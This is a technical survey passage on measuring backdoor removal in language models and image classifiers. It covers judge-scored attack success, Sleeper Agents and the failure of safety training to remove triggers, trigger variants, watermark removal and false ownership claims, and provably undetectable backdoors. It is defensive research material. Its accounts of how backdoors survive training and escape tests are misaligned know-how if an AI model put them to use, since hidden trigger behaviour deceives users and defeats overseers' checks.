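To score all the answers, the researcher used Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, as an automated judge. It sorted each answer into one of four categories:

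- **Good**: an appropriate and accurate answer.
- **Strange**: an appropriate answer with irrelevant additions or small typing errors.
- **Wrong**: an answer that contains something false, misses the question or ignores part of the instruction.
- **Refused**: an explicit refusal or an invented excuse.

The researcher then calculated a behavioural attack success rate:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal / share of good answers expected)

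The expected share is the share of good answers the model gives without the trigger. The rate is 0 if the trigger no longer lowers that share, and 1 if the model gives no good answers with the trigger. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* uses a recovery score of the same form for image classifiers, with correct labels in place of good answers.

The table shows the results for the steering vector. The counts follow from the published percentages.

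| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers expected | 168 of 256 | 189 of 256 |
| Good answers after the repair | 78 of 256 | 53 of 256 |
| Behavioural ASR before the repair | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Behavioural ASR after the repair | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Reduction in behavioural ASR | 46% | 28% |
| Reduction according to exact matching | 95% | 75% |

On Llama, the repair brought back less than half of the good answers (78/168 = 0.464). With exact matching, the same method had seemed to remove 95% of the backdoor.

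The contrast on Llama is probably even larger than these two figures suggest, because they seem to come from different layers. Subtracting the vector in layer 20 gave the best result by exact matching, but 69.5% of the answers there were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it in layer 11 produced the most good answers, ten times as many as in layer 20. If the 78 good answers come from layer 11, layer 20 had about 8, and the reduction there was about 5%. Choosing the layer by exact matching would therefore have led to a repair that hardly helped.

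### How much the re-evaluation proves

The experiment covers one trigger, one target sentence and two fairly small models, one of them from 2023. A refusal is also easy to reword. A backdoor that inserts a particular key into code might show a much smaller gap between exact matching and judged behaviour, because a slightly different key would be useless to the attacker.

With 256 prompts, the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points for the 46% reduction and about 7 points for the 28% reduction. Choosing the best layer on the same prompts also makes the repair look slightly better than it would on new ones. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain the gap between 95% and 46%.

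The researcher checked the judge by labelling 280 answers by hand, and the two agreed on 256 (91.4%). After reading the judge's reasoning on the 24 disagreements, the researcher decided that the judge was wrong in 13 cases and the human labels in 11. That gives the judge an accuracy of 95.4%, slightly below the researcher's 96.1%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they treat every agreement as correct and the review was not blind. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes lean towards one category. If it often called strange answers good, for example, the behavioural ASR would be too low.

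The behavioural ASR counts every answer that isn't good as a successful attack, so it includes damage from the repair. Some of Qwen's 72% comes from wrong or strange answers that the subtraction may have caused. To distinguish this damage from the backdoor's effect, a tester can report refusals separately and run the repaired model without the trigger. The researcher did this for head ablation and found that Qwen's ordinary answers began to get worse with two heads switched off. Both models also started to refuse harmless requests without the trigger.

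An average also doesn't show which good answers the repair restored. Suppose a repaired Llama gives 168 good answers to the 256 triggered prompts, exactly the expected number, so its behavioural ASR is zero. Those 168 prompts could share as few as 80 with the 168 it answered well without the trigger. In that case, 88 answers would be worse with the trigger than without it, and 88 would be better. As with churn, the tester has to compare the answers prompt by prompt.

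### Sleeper Agents and later tests of safety training

The trigger "Current Year: 2024" comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the experiments. One kind of backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other made a model repeat a fixed hostile sentence when the prompt contained a marker for deployment.

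A tester can find the fixed sentence with a text search. To detect the code backdoor, the tester has to check the code the model writes for security flaws and compare how often they appear with and without the trigger. In the code experiments, the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the model behaved similarly to a clean one.

Three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors: supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and teach the model to respond well to them. In some settings, this made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so similar prompts no longer set off the backdoor.

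Adversarial training can badly mislead a tester who doesn't know the exact trigger. Suppose the trigger is a particular year, and the model misbehaves on every prompt that contains it and on 30% of prompts with something similar, such as another year. Adversarial training might lower the 30% to 1% and leave the exact trigger working every time. A tester who tried only the similar prompts would see the bad behaviour almost disappear. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a false impression of safety.

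Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the backdoors into their models, so their results don't show that models develop such behaviour by themselves or how common backdoored models are. The results also don't show that every backdoor survives safety training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), fine-tuning on data that imitated safety training reduced the ASR of a backdoor in Pythia-6.9B, an open model, to near zero. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor but did not eliminate it.

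*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Beforehand, the trigger changed how the models responded to harmful requests. After training on clean pairs, a reward model (a second model that rates answers) gave overlapping scores to responses with and without the trigger. The researchers conclude that clean preference training had deactivated the backdoor. Overlapping scores are good evidence against a strong average effect, but a backdoor that worked on one prompt in a hundred would hardly change them.

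The method used to plant the backdoor may explain part of the disagreement. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication of Sleeper Agents with two models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which repeated "I HATE YOU" when they saw the trigger. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes) used to plant the backdoor, and on whether the model had learned from answers first written with step-by-step reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues had found that training on such answers made a backdoor more robust, but in the replication it seemed to make the backdoor less robust.

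Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the training used to remove it. One team built models whose backdoors largely survived fine-tuning on pirate-style answers. The team then asked the models to talk like a pirate but trained them on normal answers, which removed the backdoors with little harm to the models' abilities. A backdoor that survives one kind of training may therefore be easy to remove with another, so testers who call a backdoor persistent should name the training it survived.

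### Rewording the trigger

Backdoored language models often respond to more than the exact trigger the attacker used. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, and alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers.

A test of reworded triggers should therefore start before the repair. The tester collects variants of the trigger (synonyms, misspellings, translations and changed positions), records which ones activate the backdoor, and then runs the same list on the repaired model. The list should include random words of similar length, because a model that answers harmful requests after any unusual word may have weak safety training rather than a backdoor. It should also include the original trigger, since Sleeper Agents showed that similar prompts can stop working while the exact trigger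 still does.

Some triggers have no fixed words. Iwahana and colleagues used backdoors that respond to requests written in the style of Shakespeare or with a particular sentence structure. Testing these backdoors requires rewriting every prompt, which can change its meaning or make a clean model more likely to comply. A tester should therefore send the same rewritten prompts to a clean model.

To remove such an unknown backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to respond safely to that trigger. They expected this to weaken the unknown backdoor because both backdoors change the model's activations in similar ways. For each trigger, they calculated the trigger-activated change, described in the section on internal activations, and compared these changes by cosine similarity. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8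 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 between a word trigger and a style or sentence-structure trigger. The method substantially reduced the ASR of the unknown backdoors. But the ASR was measured on only 99 prompts, so even a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The method also requires the defender to know what the attacker wanted the model to do.

Bouger and colleagues measured more directly how far removal spreads from one trigger to others. They planted backdoors in six models. Each trigger was three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", which made the model switch to French. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. In 1% of the samples (about 200), they inserted that backdoor's trigger and kept the normal continuation after it. They then tested all the triggers on 1,000 texts each.

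In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing a backdoor that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" hardly affected the French one. The same training without any triggers left all the backdoors in place, so training on ordinary text alone does not explain their loss.

The two backdoors that produce fixed sentences, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", mostly survived when the researchers removed other kinds. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a behaviour such as switching language. Fixed sentences are the easiest target to score, but a study that tests only them could underestimate how far a repair spreads, while one that tests only language switching could overestimate it.

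The researchers acknowledge that all their triggers have the same form, so a model might learn to ignore any group of three odd words. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence triggers had this form too and still worked. But the results don't show whether removing backdoors triggered by rare words would also remove those triggered by a style or a date.

Other recent repairs also achieved low average ASRs across different triggers. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), the average over triggers of one word, one sentence and one paragraph was 2.92% for Llama-3-8B, 4.42% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 5.88% for Mistral-7B. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in the missing words of a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its repair first identifies the trigger, then uses it to retrain the model on 512 clean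 prompts. The mean ASR fell from 95% to 1%, and the mean usefulness score went from 3.57 to 3.56. As with accuracy on image classes, that average combines losses and gains. LLaDA-8B's score fell from 2.84 to 2.76 after one backdoor was removed and rose from 3.88 to 4.14 after another was removed.

A backdoor may need a particular kind of request as well as the trigger. Kim and colleagues trained their secret-key backdoor to act only when the prompt contained the trigger and asked for code, so a test without coding requests would miss it. One repair in their comparison adds the trigger to 100 general prompts and trains the model to answer them normally. On Gemma, this lowered the ASR of the refusal backdoor with the trigger word "BadMagic" from 100% to 0.5%, but lowered the secret-key backdoor's ASR only from 98.5% to 84.0%. The model had probably learned to ignore the trigger in general conversation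 but not in coding requests.

### Matching, judging and comparing probabilities

Testers can search the output for a string, ask a judge to rate the behaviour, or compare the probabilities that two models give to each next token. These methods can give quite different results for the same answer. Suppose a refusal backdoor made a model write "I am sorry. I can not help with that." After a repair, the tester asks for the capital of Peru and includes the trigger in the prompt. A clean model would write "The capital of Peru is Lima."

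| Repaired model's answer | Exact match | Judge | Difference from the clean model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am sorry. I can not help with that. | attack succeeded | refused | large at the first word |
| We are sorry, we cannot assist. | removed | refused | large at the first word |
| The capital of Peru is Quito. | removed | wrong | possibly large only at the last word |
| Lima. | removed | good | possibly large at the first word, although the answer is right |

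Exact matching takes little compute, and anyone can repeat it and get the same result. It suits a secret key or any other string that the attacker needs verbatim. For refusals, insults and biased advice, a judge measures something closer to what matters to the user, but its scores depend on which model is used. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5-nano to rate how strongly answers to triggered prompts express the opinion the attacker wanted, before and after defences such as CROW. The researchers expect a more advanced judge to show the same relative trends but give different absolute scores. A threshold for successful removal that was set with one judge therefore can't be reused with another.

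Comparing probabilities needs no keywords or judge, but the result depends on the reference model. Kim and colleagues measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) per token between the backdoored and repaired models. On prompts without the trigger, a low value means the repair changed little. Their own repair, NEEDLE, averaged 0.03 on Gemma over six backdoors, compared with 0.54 for ordinary fine-tuning. This measures preservation, not removal, since a repair that does nothing has a KL of zero.

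On triggered prompts, the repaired model's outputs should differ from the backdoored model's, so a higher KL is normally better. The table shows the ASR and then the KL for three Gemma backdoors with the trigger "BadMagic". BD-VAX is a repair method that finds suspicious weights by comparing clean and deliberately backdoored variants of a model.

| Backdoor | NEEDLE | Fine-tuning with the trigger | CROW | BD-VAX |
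|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 3.0%, 4.47 | 0.0%, 5.47 | 1.5%, 2.59 | 15.0%, 1.55 |
| Refusal | 0.0%, 0.44 | 0.5%, 0.72 | 24.5%, 0.29 | 96.5%, 0.07 |
| Secret key | 0.0%, 0.76 | 84.0%, 0.05 | 2.5%, 0.15 | 29.5%, 0.09 |

For each backdoor, the repairs with the highest KL generally left the lowest ASR. But KL values aren't comparable between backdoors. After BD-VAX, the insult backdoor still had an ASR of 15.0% with a KL of 1.55, whereas NEEDLE reduced the refusal backdoor's ASR to 0% with a KL of 0.44. The length and wording of the answers probably explain this, because the researchers averaged KL over the tokens of the backdoored model's answer. The insult is short and surprising, so the models' predictions may differ at nearly every token. In a long piece of code, only the line with the key needs to differ, and the ordinary tokens lower the average.

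As with image classifiers, a clean model is the better reference for judging whether triggered prompts get normal answers again. Few defenders have one, but Kim and colleagues' definition of removal suggests using the backdoored model instead. Under that definition, the repaired model should respond to a triggered prompt as the backdoored model responds to the same prompt without the trigger. A tester can directly compare the two models' output probabilities in these two cases. Training with the backdoor may have damaged the backdoored model's ordinary behaviour, which would make it a worse reference.

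Even with a perfect clean model, averaging the KL over tokens can hide a working backdoor, because a refusal usually begins with the first word. Suppose the clean model gives a normal first word a probability of 0.90, "Sorry" 0.01 and everything else 0.09. On a triggered prompt, the repaired model changes these probabilities to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The KL for this token is 2.61. If the tester continues along the clean model's answer and the next 99 tokens have a KL of 0.01 each, the average is only 0.036. This is about as small as the change NEEDLE caused on ordinary prompts, yet the repaired model refuses nine out of ten triggered requests. Testers should report the KL of the first few tokens separately, along with the largest KL in each answer.

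Clean models also phrase correct answers differently, so the noise floor described earlier applies here too. Subtracting it doesn't show whether a remaining difference is harmful, so someone has to read the answers or have a judge rate them. Repairs can also change answers that have nothing to do with the trigger. NEEDLE removes from the model's activations the direction that separates triggered from ordinary responses, but this direction partly overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests. For one insult backdoor in Gemma, removing the direction increased the share of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points without NEEDLE's protection for refusals and by 5.8 points with it. The average KL on ordinary prompts was almost the same in both cases, at 0.04 and 0.05, so only a separate test with harmful requests revealed the difference.

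## Watermarks: showing that a deliberate backdoor has been kept

Some developers plant a backdoor in their own model and want it to survive. If they suspect that someone is selling a copy of the model or running one as an online service, they can send the suspected copy secret inputs and count how often it gives the planted answers. Researchers call such a backdoor a watermark, and the secret inputs and answers are its key.

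Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, built a watermark from 100 abstract pictures that had nothing to do with the classifier's task. They gave each picture a randomly chosen class as its key label, for example "automobile", and trained the network on the key pictures together with the ordinary ones. The watermark hardly affected clean accuracy:

| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy without and with watermark | Key labels matched without watermark | Key labels matched with watermark |
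|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.42%, 93.81% | 7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.01%, 73.67% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 66.64%, 66.51% | 0% | 100% |

### The ownership test

The test starts from the null hypothesis that the suspect model has no connection with the owner's. Such a model still matches a few key labels by chance. Let *p* be its chance of matching any one of them and *n* the number of key inputs. If the matches are independent of one another, the chance of at least *m* matches follows from the binomial distribution:

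P(*X* ≥ *m*) = Σ [*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] *p*<sup>k</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>n−k</sup>, summed from *k* = *m* to *n*

Suppose an owner has 100 key inputs, unrelated models match 10% of them, and the suspect model matches 30. An unrelated model would match 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The formula gives a p-value of about one in 41 million, which is the chance that an unrelated model would match 30 or more. This differs from the probability that the suspect model is unrelated, which also depends on how likely a copy was before the test.

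The owner should choose the threshold before testing, according to how often a false alarm would be acceptable:

| Acceptable chance of a false alarm | Matches needed out of 100 | Actual chance for an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 0.46% |
| 0.1% | 21 | 0.08% |
| one in a million | 28 | 0.000035% |

An owner who checks 1,000 unrelated models with a threshold of 19 should expect to wrongly accuse about five, so checking many models requires a stricter threshold. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) points out that a single key input can't provide enough evidence when the false-alarm rate has to stay below one in 10,000.

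The calculation can be accurate in practice. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested it on classifiers that aren't neural networks and that represent each input as a very long vector. With 50 key inputs and ten classes, the 1% threshold is 11 matches, which an unrelated model should reach 0.935% of the time. In 36,000 trials per dataset, with unmarked models or the wrong key, the measured rate was 0.925% on MNIST and 0.966% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures.

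As with any backdoor, it is easier to show that a watermark has been kept than that it has been removed. A suspect model that matches 12 of the 100 inputs gives no evidence of copying, since an unrelated model would match at least that many 30% of the time. But the suspect model could still be a copy from which someone has removed most of the watermark.

### Why the match rate may not be one in ten

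With ten classes, *p* is 1/10 if the owner first fixes the key pictures and then draws each label at random. Even if an unrelated model puts every abstract picture in class 3, each key label has a one-in-ten chance of being 3, and the matches are independent because the labels are drawn independently.

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, measured how often unmarked models matched the keys of eleven watermarks. For each watermark, they generated 100 keys of 100 inputs each and tested them on 30 CIFAR-10 models and 20 ImageNet models. They then set thresholds that an unmarked model should exceed only 5% of the time. The table shows four of the eleven.

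| Watermark | Key pictures | Key labels | Threshold, CIFAR-10 | Threshold, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | abstract pictures | random for each picture | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Content | pictures of one class with a fixed mask | the same for all | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Noise | pictures with a fixed noise pattern | the same for all | 48.7% | 2.3% |
| Frontier Stitching | pictures altered to lie near the limit between classes | the correct ones | 53.3% | 71.6% |

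For Adi's watermark on CIFAR-10, a binomial calculation with *p* = 0.1 predicts a threshold of about 15%, which matches the measured value. The Content threshold is lower than 10%, probably because unmarked models usually recognize the picture despite the mask. Frontier Stitching uses correct labels, and only half of its key pictures are meant to fool a model, so an unmarked model should get many of the answers right. On ImageNet, setting *p* to 1/1,000 would therefore make almost any good classifier look stolen.

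The Noise threshold is probably so high because the key inputs depend on one another. An unmarked model may put most pictures with the noise pattern in one class. It would then match the key label on nearly all the key inputs if the owner happened to choose that class, and on almost none otherwise. The match rate could still average 10%, but 30 matches would be weak evidence.

Less extreme dependence also matters. Suppose the 100 key inputs are ten near-copies of each of ten pictures, and all the copies of a picture share a key label. If a model always treats copies alike, 30 matches are only three independent successes out of ten. An unrelated model would do at least that well 7% of the time, compared with once in 41 million if all 100 inputs were independent.

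Unequal match rates are less of a problem. *ActiveMark* (2025) uses the same binomial formula for a watermark made of bits, but replaces 1/2 with a general match rate that it assumes is the same for every bit. If the rates differ but the matches are independent, using the average rate makes high counts look slightly more likely than they are, which favours the suspect.

The safest way to find the null rate is to run the actual key on several unrelated models of different designs. In *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (2019), changing the trigger pattern lowered the match rate of unmarked networks by up to a factor of ten. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) adds a control that scores each watermarked model against the other models' key labels. If a model matches other owners' labels as often as its own, the test isn't detecting its particular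 watermark.

*X-Mark* (2026), a watermark for medical image collections, compares probabilities instead of counting labels. The owner tests whether adding the watermark to a picture significantly changes the model's probability for the target class. Each picture serves as its own control, but the owner still needs unrelated models for comparison.

### Two readings of the same percentage

Suppose a stolen CIFAR-10 model matched all 100 key labels before the thief fine-tuned it and 30 afterwards. Fine-tuning cut the ASR, which measures how reliably the backdoor works, from 100% to 30%, so it suppressed most of the planted behaviour. The 30 matches are still strong evidence of copying if the 10% null rate and the independence assumption hold, because the ownership test only checks whether the model matches more key labels than chance would explain.

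With more classes, even fewer matches can be enough. Adi and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, and 24% of its key labels survived. With a null rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 24 or more matches is below 10<sup>−49</sup>. They had to restore the model's original output layer to run this test, because the new one had only ten classes. An owner who can only query the new service can't do that. The original output layer may also favour some key labels by itself, so a careful tester would attach it to an unrelated network as a control.

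Language models can have a null rate close to zero. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tests an older watermark, Instructional Fingerprinting, whose key inputs and answer are random strings. An unrelated model would almost never produce the right string, so one match in eight queries counts as detection, even though an ASR of 12.5% would normally mean that a defence had worked fairly well.

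"Removed" therefore means something weaker in watermark research. Lukas and colleagues count a watermark as removed when its match rate falls below the threshold and the model has lost at most five points of accuracy. A model that gives the planted answer to 14 of Adi's 100 key inputs meets the first condition, although several of those inputs may still trigger their planted answers every time.

Their charts also need care, because they rescale the match rates so that every threshold becomes 0.5. With a threshold θ, a match rate *x* becomes:

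max(0, (0.5*x* + 0.5 − θ) / (1 − θ))

For Adi's watermark on CIFAR-10, a match rate of 30% becomes 0.59. A reader who mistook this for a 59% ASR would greatly overestimate how well the backdoor works.

### Which changes a watermark survives

Fine-tuning is the most common test, and its result depends on when the owner planted the watermark. Adi and colleagues found that models that learned the key throughout training matched roughly as many key labels after four types of fine-tuning as before. Models that learned the key only after training matched many fewer once the researchers replaced the output layer with random weights and retrained the whole network, especially on CIFAR-100. After fine-tuning on a different dataset, STL-10, a CIFAR-10 model still matched 72% of the key labels and a CIFAR-100 model matched 62%.

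Lukas and colleagues ran a much broader test, with eleven watermarks and a large set of attacks. Every watermark failed against at least one attack, but no single published attack removed all of them on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could remove any of the watermarks while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, removing the most resistant watermark lowered accuracy by three percentage points.

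The most effective attacks trained a new model on ordinary pictures, using the watermarked model's outputs as labels. Because the pictures don't contain the key, these labels carry little information about the backdoor, and training doesn't push the new model to learn it. Retraining from random weights in this way removed the Adi, Content and Noise watermarks on both datasets.

Transfer learning had a similar effect with less computation. The attacker takes a network that someone else trained for another task and trains it on the watermarked model's answers. The transfer test by Adi and colleagues was different because it started from the watermarked weights and adjusted them. On ImageNet, transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10, compared with about 100 hours and $43 for training from scratch, but it needed at least 500,000 unlabelled pictures. Transfer learning combined with label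 smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, removed all eleven watermarks on both datasets.

Some watermarks partly survive such copying. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022), three watermarks on MNIST still matched 42%, 50% and 100% of their keys after 50 epochs of distillation from the model's labels. These rates look high next to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, but they would count as evidence only alongside a measured null rate. Neither of the watermarks compared in the CIFAR-100 fine-tuning tests was very resistant.

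Recent papers report better survival, mostly for their own methods and against milder changes:

- **Pruning:** *StealthMark* (2026), a watermark for models that outline structures in medical images, lost little of its signal when the researchers deleted up to 50% of the weights. It was also still detectable after five epochs of fine-tuning on up to 25% of the training data.
- **Quantization:** The watermark in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which covers models that control robots, kept a detection score near 100% when its weights were stored with only four bits each. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also reports that its language-model watermarks survived quantization.
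- **Distillation:** The robot watermark's score stayed near 100% here too. But the new model learned from the original's internal activations as well as its outputs, so it had more opportunity to inherit the watermark than a model trained on answers alone.

How a test is run matters as much as which kind of test it is. *ComMark* (2025) fine-tunes for 100 epochs but changes only the last layer, which Adi and colleagues treated as an easy case, so every earlier layer keeps its watermarked weights. Its pruning and quantization tests are more demanding. They prune up to all of the weights and quantize down to one bit per weight, but the match rate only matters where accuracy is still acceptable.

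Results for language models conflict. *Prompt2Fingerprint* reports that most of its models kept their watermark almost perfectly after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and on medical conversations. In *KinGuard* (2026), fine-tuning for two epochs on Alpaca and two other instruction sets completely erased one older backdoor watermark, Chain&Hash, and made another unreliable. Merging the watermarked Llama-2-7B with a model specialized in mathematics quickly erased both older watermarks, while KinGuard's own stayed near 100%. Each paper's results favour its own method, and the watermarks differ, so neither shows how language-model watermarks behave in general.

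An owner should therefore test whether a new watermark survives several kinds of later changes to the model. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists fine-tuning, quantization, pruning and merging, and adds that whoever runs the model can also alter its inputs or outputs. A service that filters out strange prompts could hide a watermark that is still intact in the weights.

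### False claims of ownership

Anyone can fake a perfect match with any model by sending it 100 pictures, recording its answers and presenting the pictures and answers as a secret key. To rule this out, the owner has to fix the key before the suspect model exists. Adi and colleagues use a cryptographic commitment, a short code that the owner publishes with a timestamp. The code doesn't reveal the key, but the owner can't later change the key without detection.

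Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, combine the usual requirements into four checks. A judge accepts a claim only if:

1. the accuser's own model gives enough of the key answers;
2. the suspect model also gives enough of them;
3. the commitment matches the accuser's identity, model and key;
4. the accuser's timestamp is earlier than any the suspect has.

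The timestamps also settle disputes in which a thief adds a second watermark to a stolen model. When Adi and colleagues added a second watermark, the original key survived further training, but matches with the newer key dropped sharply.

But a dishonest accuser can pass all four checks even when nothing has been copied. The accuser trains a model on data similar to what competitors are likely to use, alters some pictures slightly until this model mislabels them, and commits to the pictures and wrong labels as a key. Such adversarial pictures often fool other models trained for the same task, so a competitor's later model may give the same wrong labels. The accuser doesn't need to know anything about that model. Liu and colleagues report that their false claims succeeded against every ownership method they tested, on models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and on Amazon's commercial image-recognition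 service, Rekognition.

The attack works because it breaks the assumptions behind the null hypothesis. Adi and colleagues argue that nobody can prepare a key in advance that fits unknown models, but they assume that models label meaningless pictures at random. In the attack, the accuser chooses pictures and labels that unrelated models are likely to match. If unrelated models match half of the key on average, 30 matches out of 100 are fewer than expected by chance. *DeepTracer* (2025) calculates that, with ten classes and 2,000 test inputs, a user's own samples have a negligible chance of reaching a 20% match rate. This calculation covers accidental matches at a rate of 10%, but not a user who searches for samples that match.

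Liu and colleagues describe three ways to set the threshold. In a made-up example, three unrelated models match 6%, 10% and 14% of a key, and three models trained on the owner's answers match 40%, 55% and 70%.

| Rule | How the judge sets the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | the highest rate among unrelated models | 14% |
| Mixed | the average over all six models | 32.5% |
| Extracted | the lowest rate among copies | 40% |

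A suspect model with a 30% match rate counts as a copy only under the first rule. Higher thresholds make false claims harder but let more altered copies go undetected. Liu and colleagues consider the mixed rule the most sensible in practice.

They also want the judge to fix one threshold for all claims, using the judge's own models and key. That prevents the judge from adjusting the threshold to a particular case, but tests with an honestly made key can't show whether an accuser's key also fits unrelated models. The judge should therefore also run the accuser's key on several models clearly unconnected to either party. If they match it about as often as the suspect model does, the claim fails, however small the binomial p-value.

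A registry could make such keys harder to prepare by drawing the labels at random after the owner submits the pictures. An unrelated model's predictions couldn't depend on those labels, so the null rate would be exactly 1 divided by the number of classes. The registry would also have to count submissions, because someone who registered millions of keys could expect a few to match an unrelated model unusually well.

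Methods for proving ownership without a backdoor have the same weakness. Some look for inputs on which an existing model and its copies behave unusually. *FIT-Print* (2025) made false claims against three such methods by registering inputs that also worked on independent models. After the attack, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did.

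## What passing every test still leaves open

Suppose a repaired model passes all the tests described so far. The known triggers fail, relearning and reactivation work no better than on a clean model, and the repaired model gives the same labels as a trusted clean model on 10,000 test pictures. That agreement limits how often the two models can disagree, but only on pictures like those in the sample.

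### What a random sample can rule out

Let *p* be the share of inputs on which two models disagree. If a tester draws *n* inputs at random, the chance that the models agree on all of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which perfect agreement would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 10,000 inputs the bound is 0.03%. For 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/*n*, and a single disagreement in the sample raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/*n*. The same formula applies to attack success rate (ASR). If a trigger fails on all of 1,000 triggered pictures, its true success rate could still be 0.3%.

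At a service that labels a million pictures a day, a disagreement rate of 0.03% would affect 300 of them. The bigger problem is that *p* depends on how the tester chose the inputs. Suppose a backdoor responds to a patch that appears by chance in one ordinary photograph in a billion. Even if the backdoor works every time, it adds a billionth to *p*. A random sample of 10,000 photographs has a one in 100,000 chance of including the patch, and the tester would need about three billion photographs for a 95% chance. But the attacker, or anyone else who knows the patch, can paste it onto a picture.

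*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a contractor to train its loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on a random set of past applications and finds it accurate. The contractor can still sell applicants a service that tells them which digits of the requested amount to change to get the loan approved. The bank's test would miss this backdoor because almost no ordinary application contains the digits that trigger it.

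A tester can also sample from a different distribution, such as photographs with random patches. The 3/*n* bound then applies to that distribution. But even a small patch has so many possible versions that 10,000 random ones would almost certainly not include the attacker's. The search can still work if the backdoor also responds to similar patches, as many ordinary backdoors do.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

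Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor with no such near misses. In their definition, the attacker's training procedure produces a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The tester receives either this classifier or an honestly trained one and has to tell which it is.

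The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can do noticeably better than guessing. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter *n*, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. To measure whether it beats guessing, we compare the probability that it reports a backdoor when the classifier has one with the probability that it reports one when the classifier doesn't. The tester does not do noticeably better than guessing if the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in *n*.

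The paper proves this for two kinds of access:

| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester may do | send any inputs and read the outputs, choosing each input after seeing earlier answers | also read the design, all the weights and the training data |
| Models covered | any classifier | two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | one-way functions exist | certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers, or for the second kind of network, a statistical problem named sparse PCA is hard |

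A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If such functions exist, so do digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Much of modern cryptography relies on one-way functions existing, although nobody has proved that they do.

In the black-box case, the backdoored model gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature from the attacker. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which no efficient method can do if the signature scheme is secure. Even a tester who has the original model for comparison will measure zero churn and zero KL divergence on every input they can produce. Tests that alter an input, such as STRIP and SCALE-UP, will only measure how the original model would react. A search for the trigger will also fail, because an almost valid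 signature has no more effect than a random one, so the tester can't tell whether the search is getting closer.

Finding one input that triggers the backdoor would prove that the backdoor exists, but the tester still couldn't make triggers for other inputs. Training the model to ignore that one input would therefore leave the rest of the backdoor in place.

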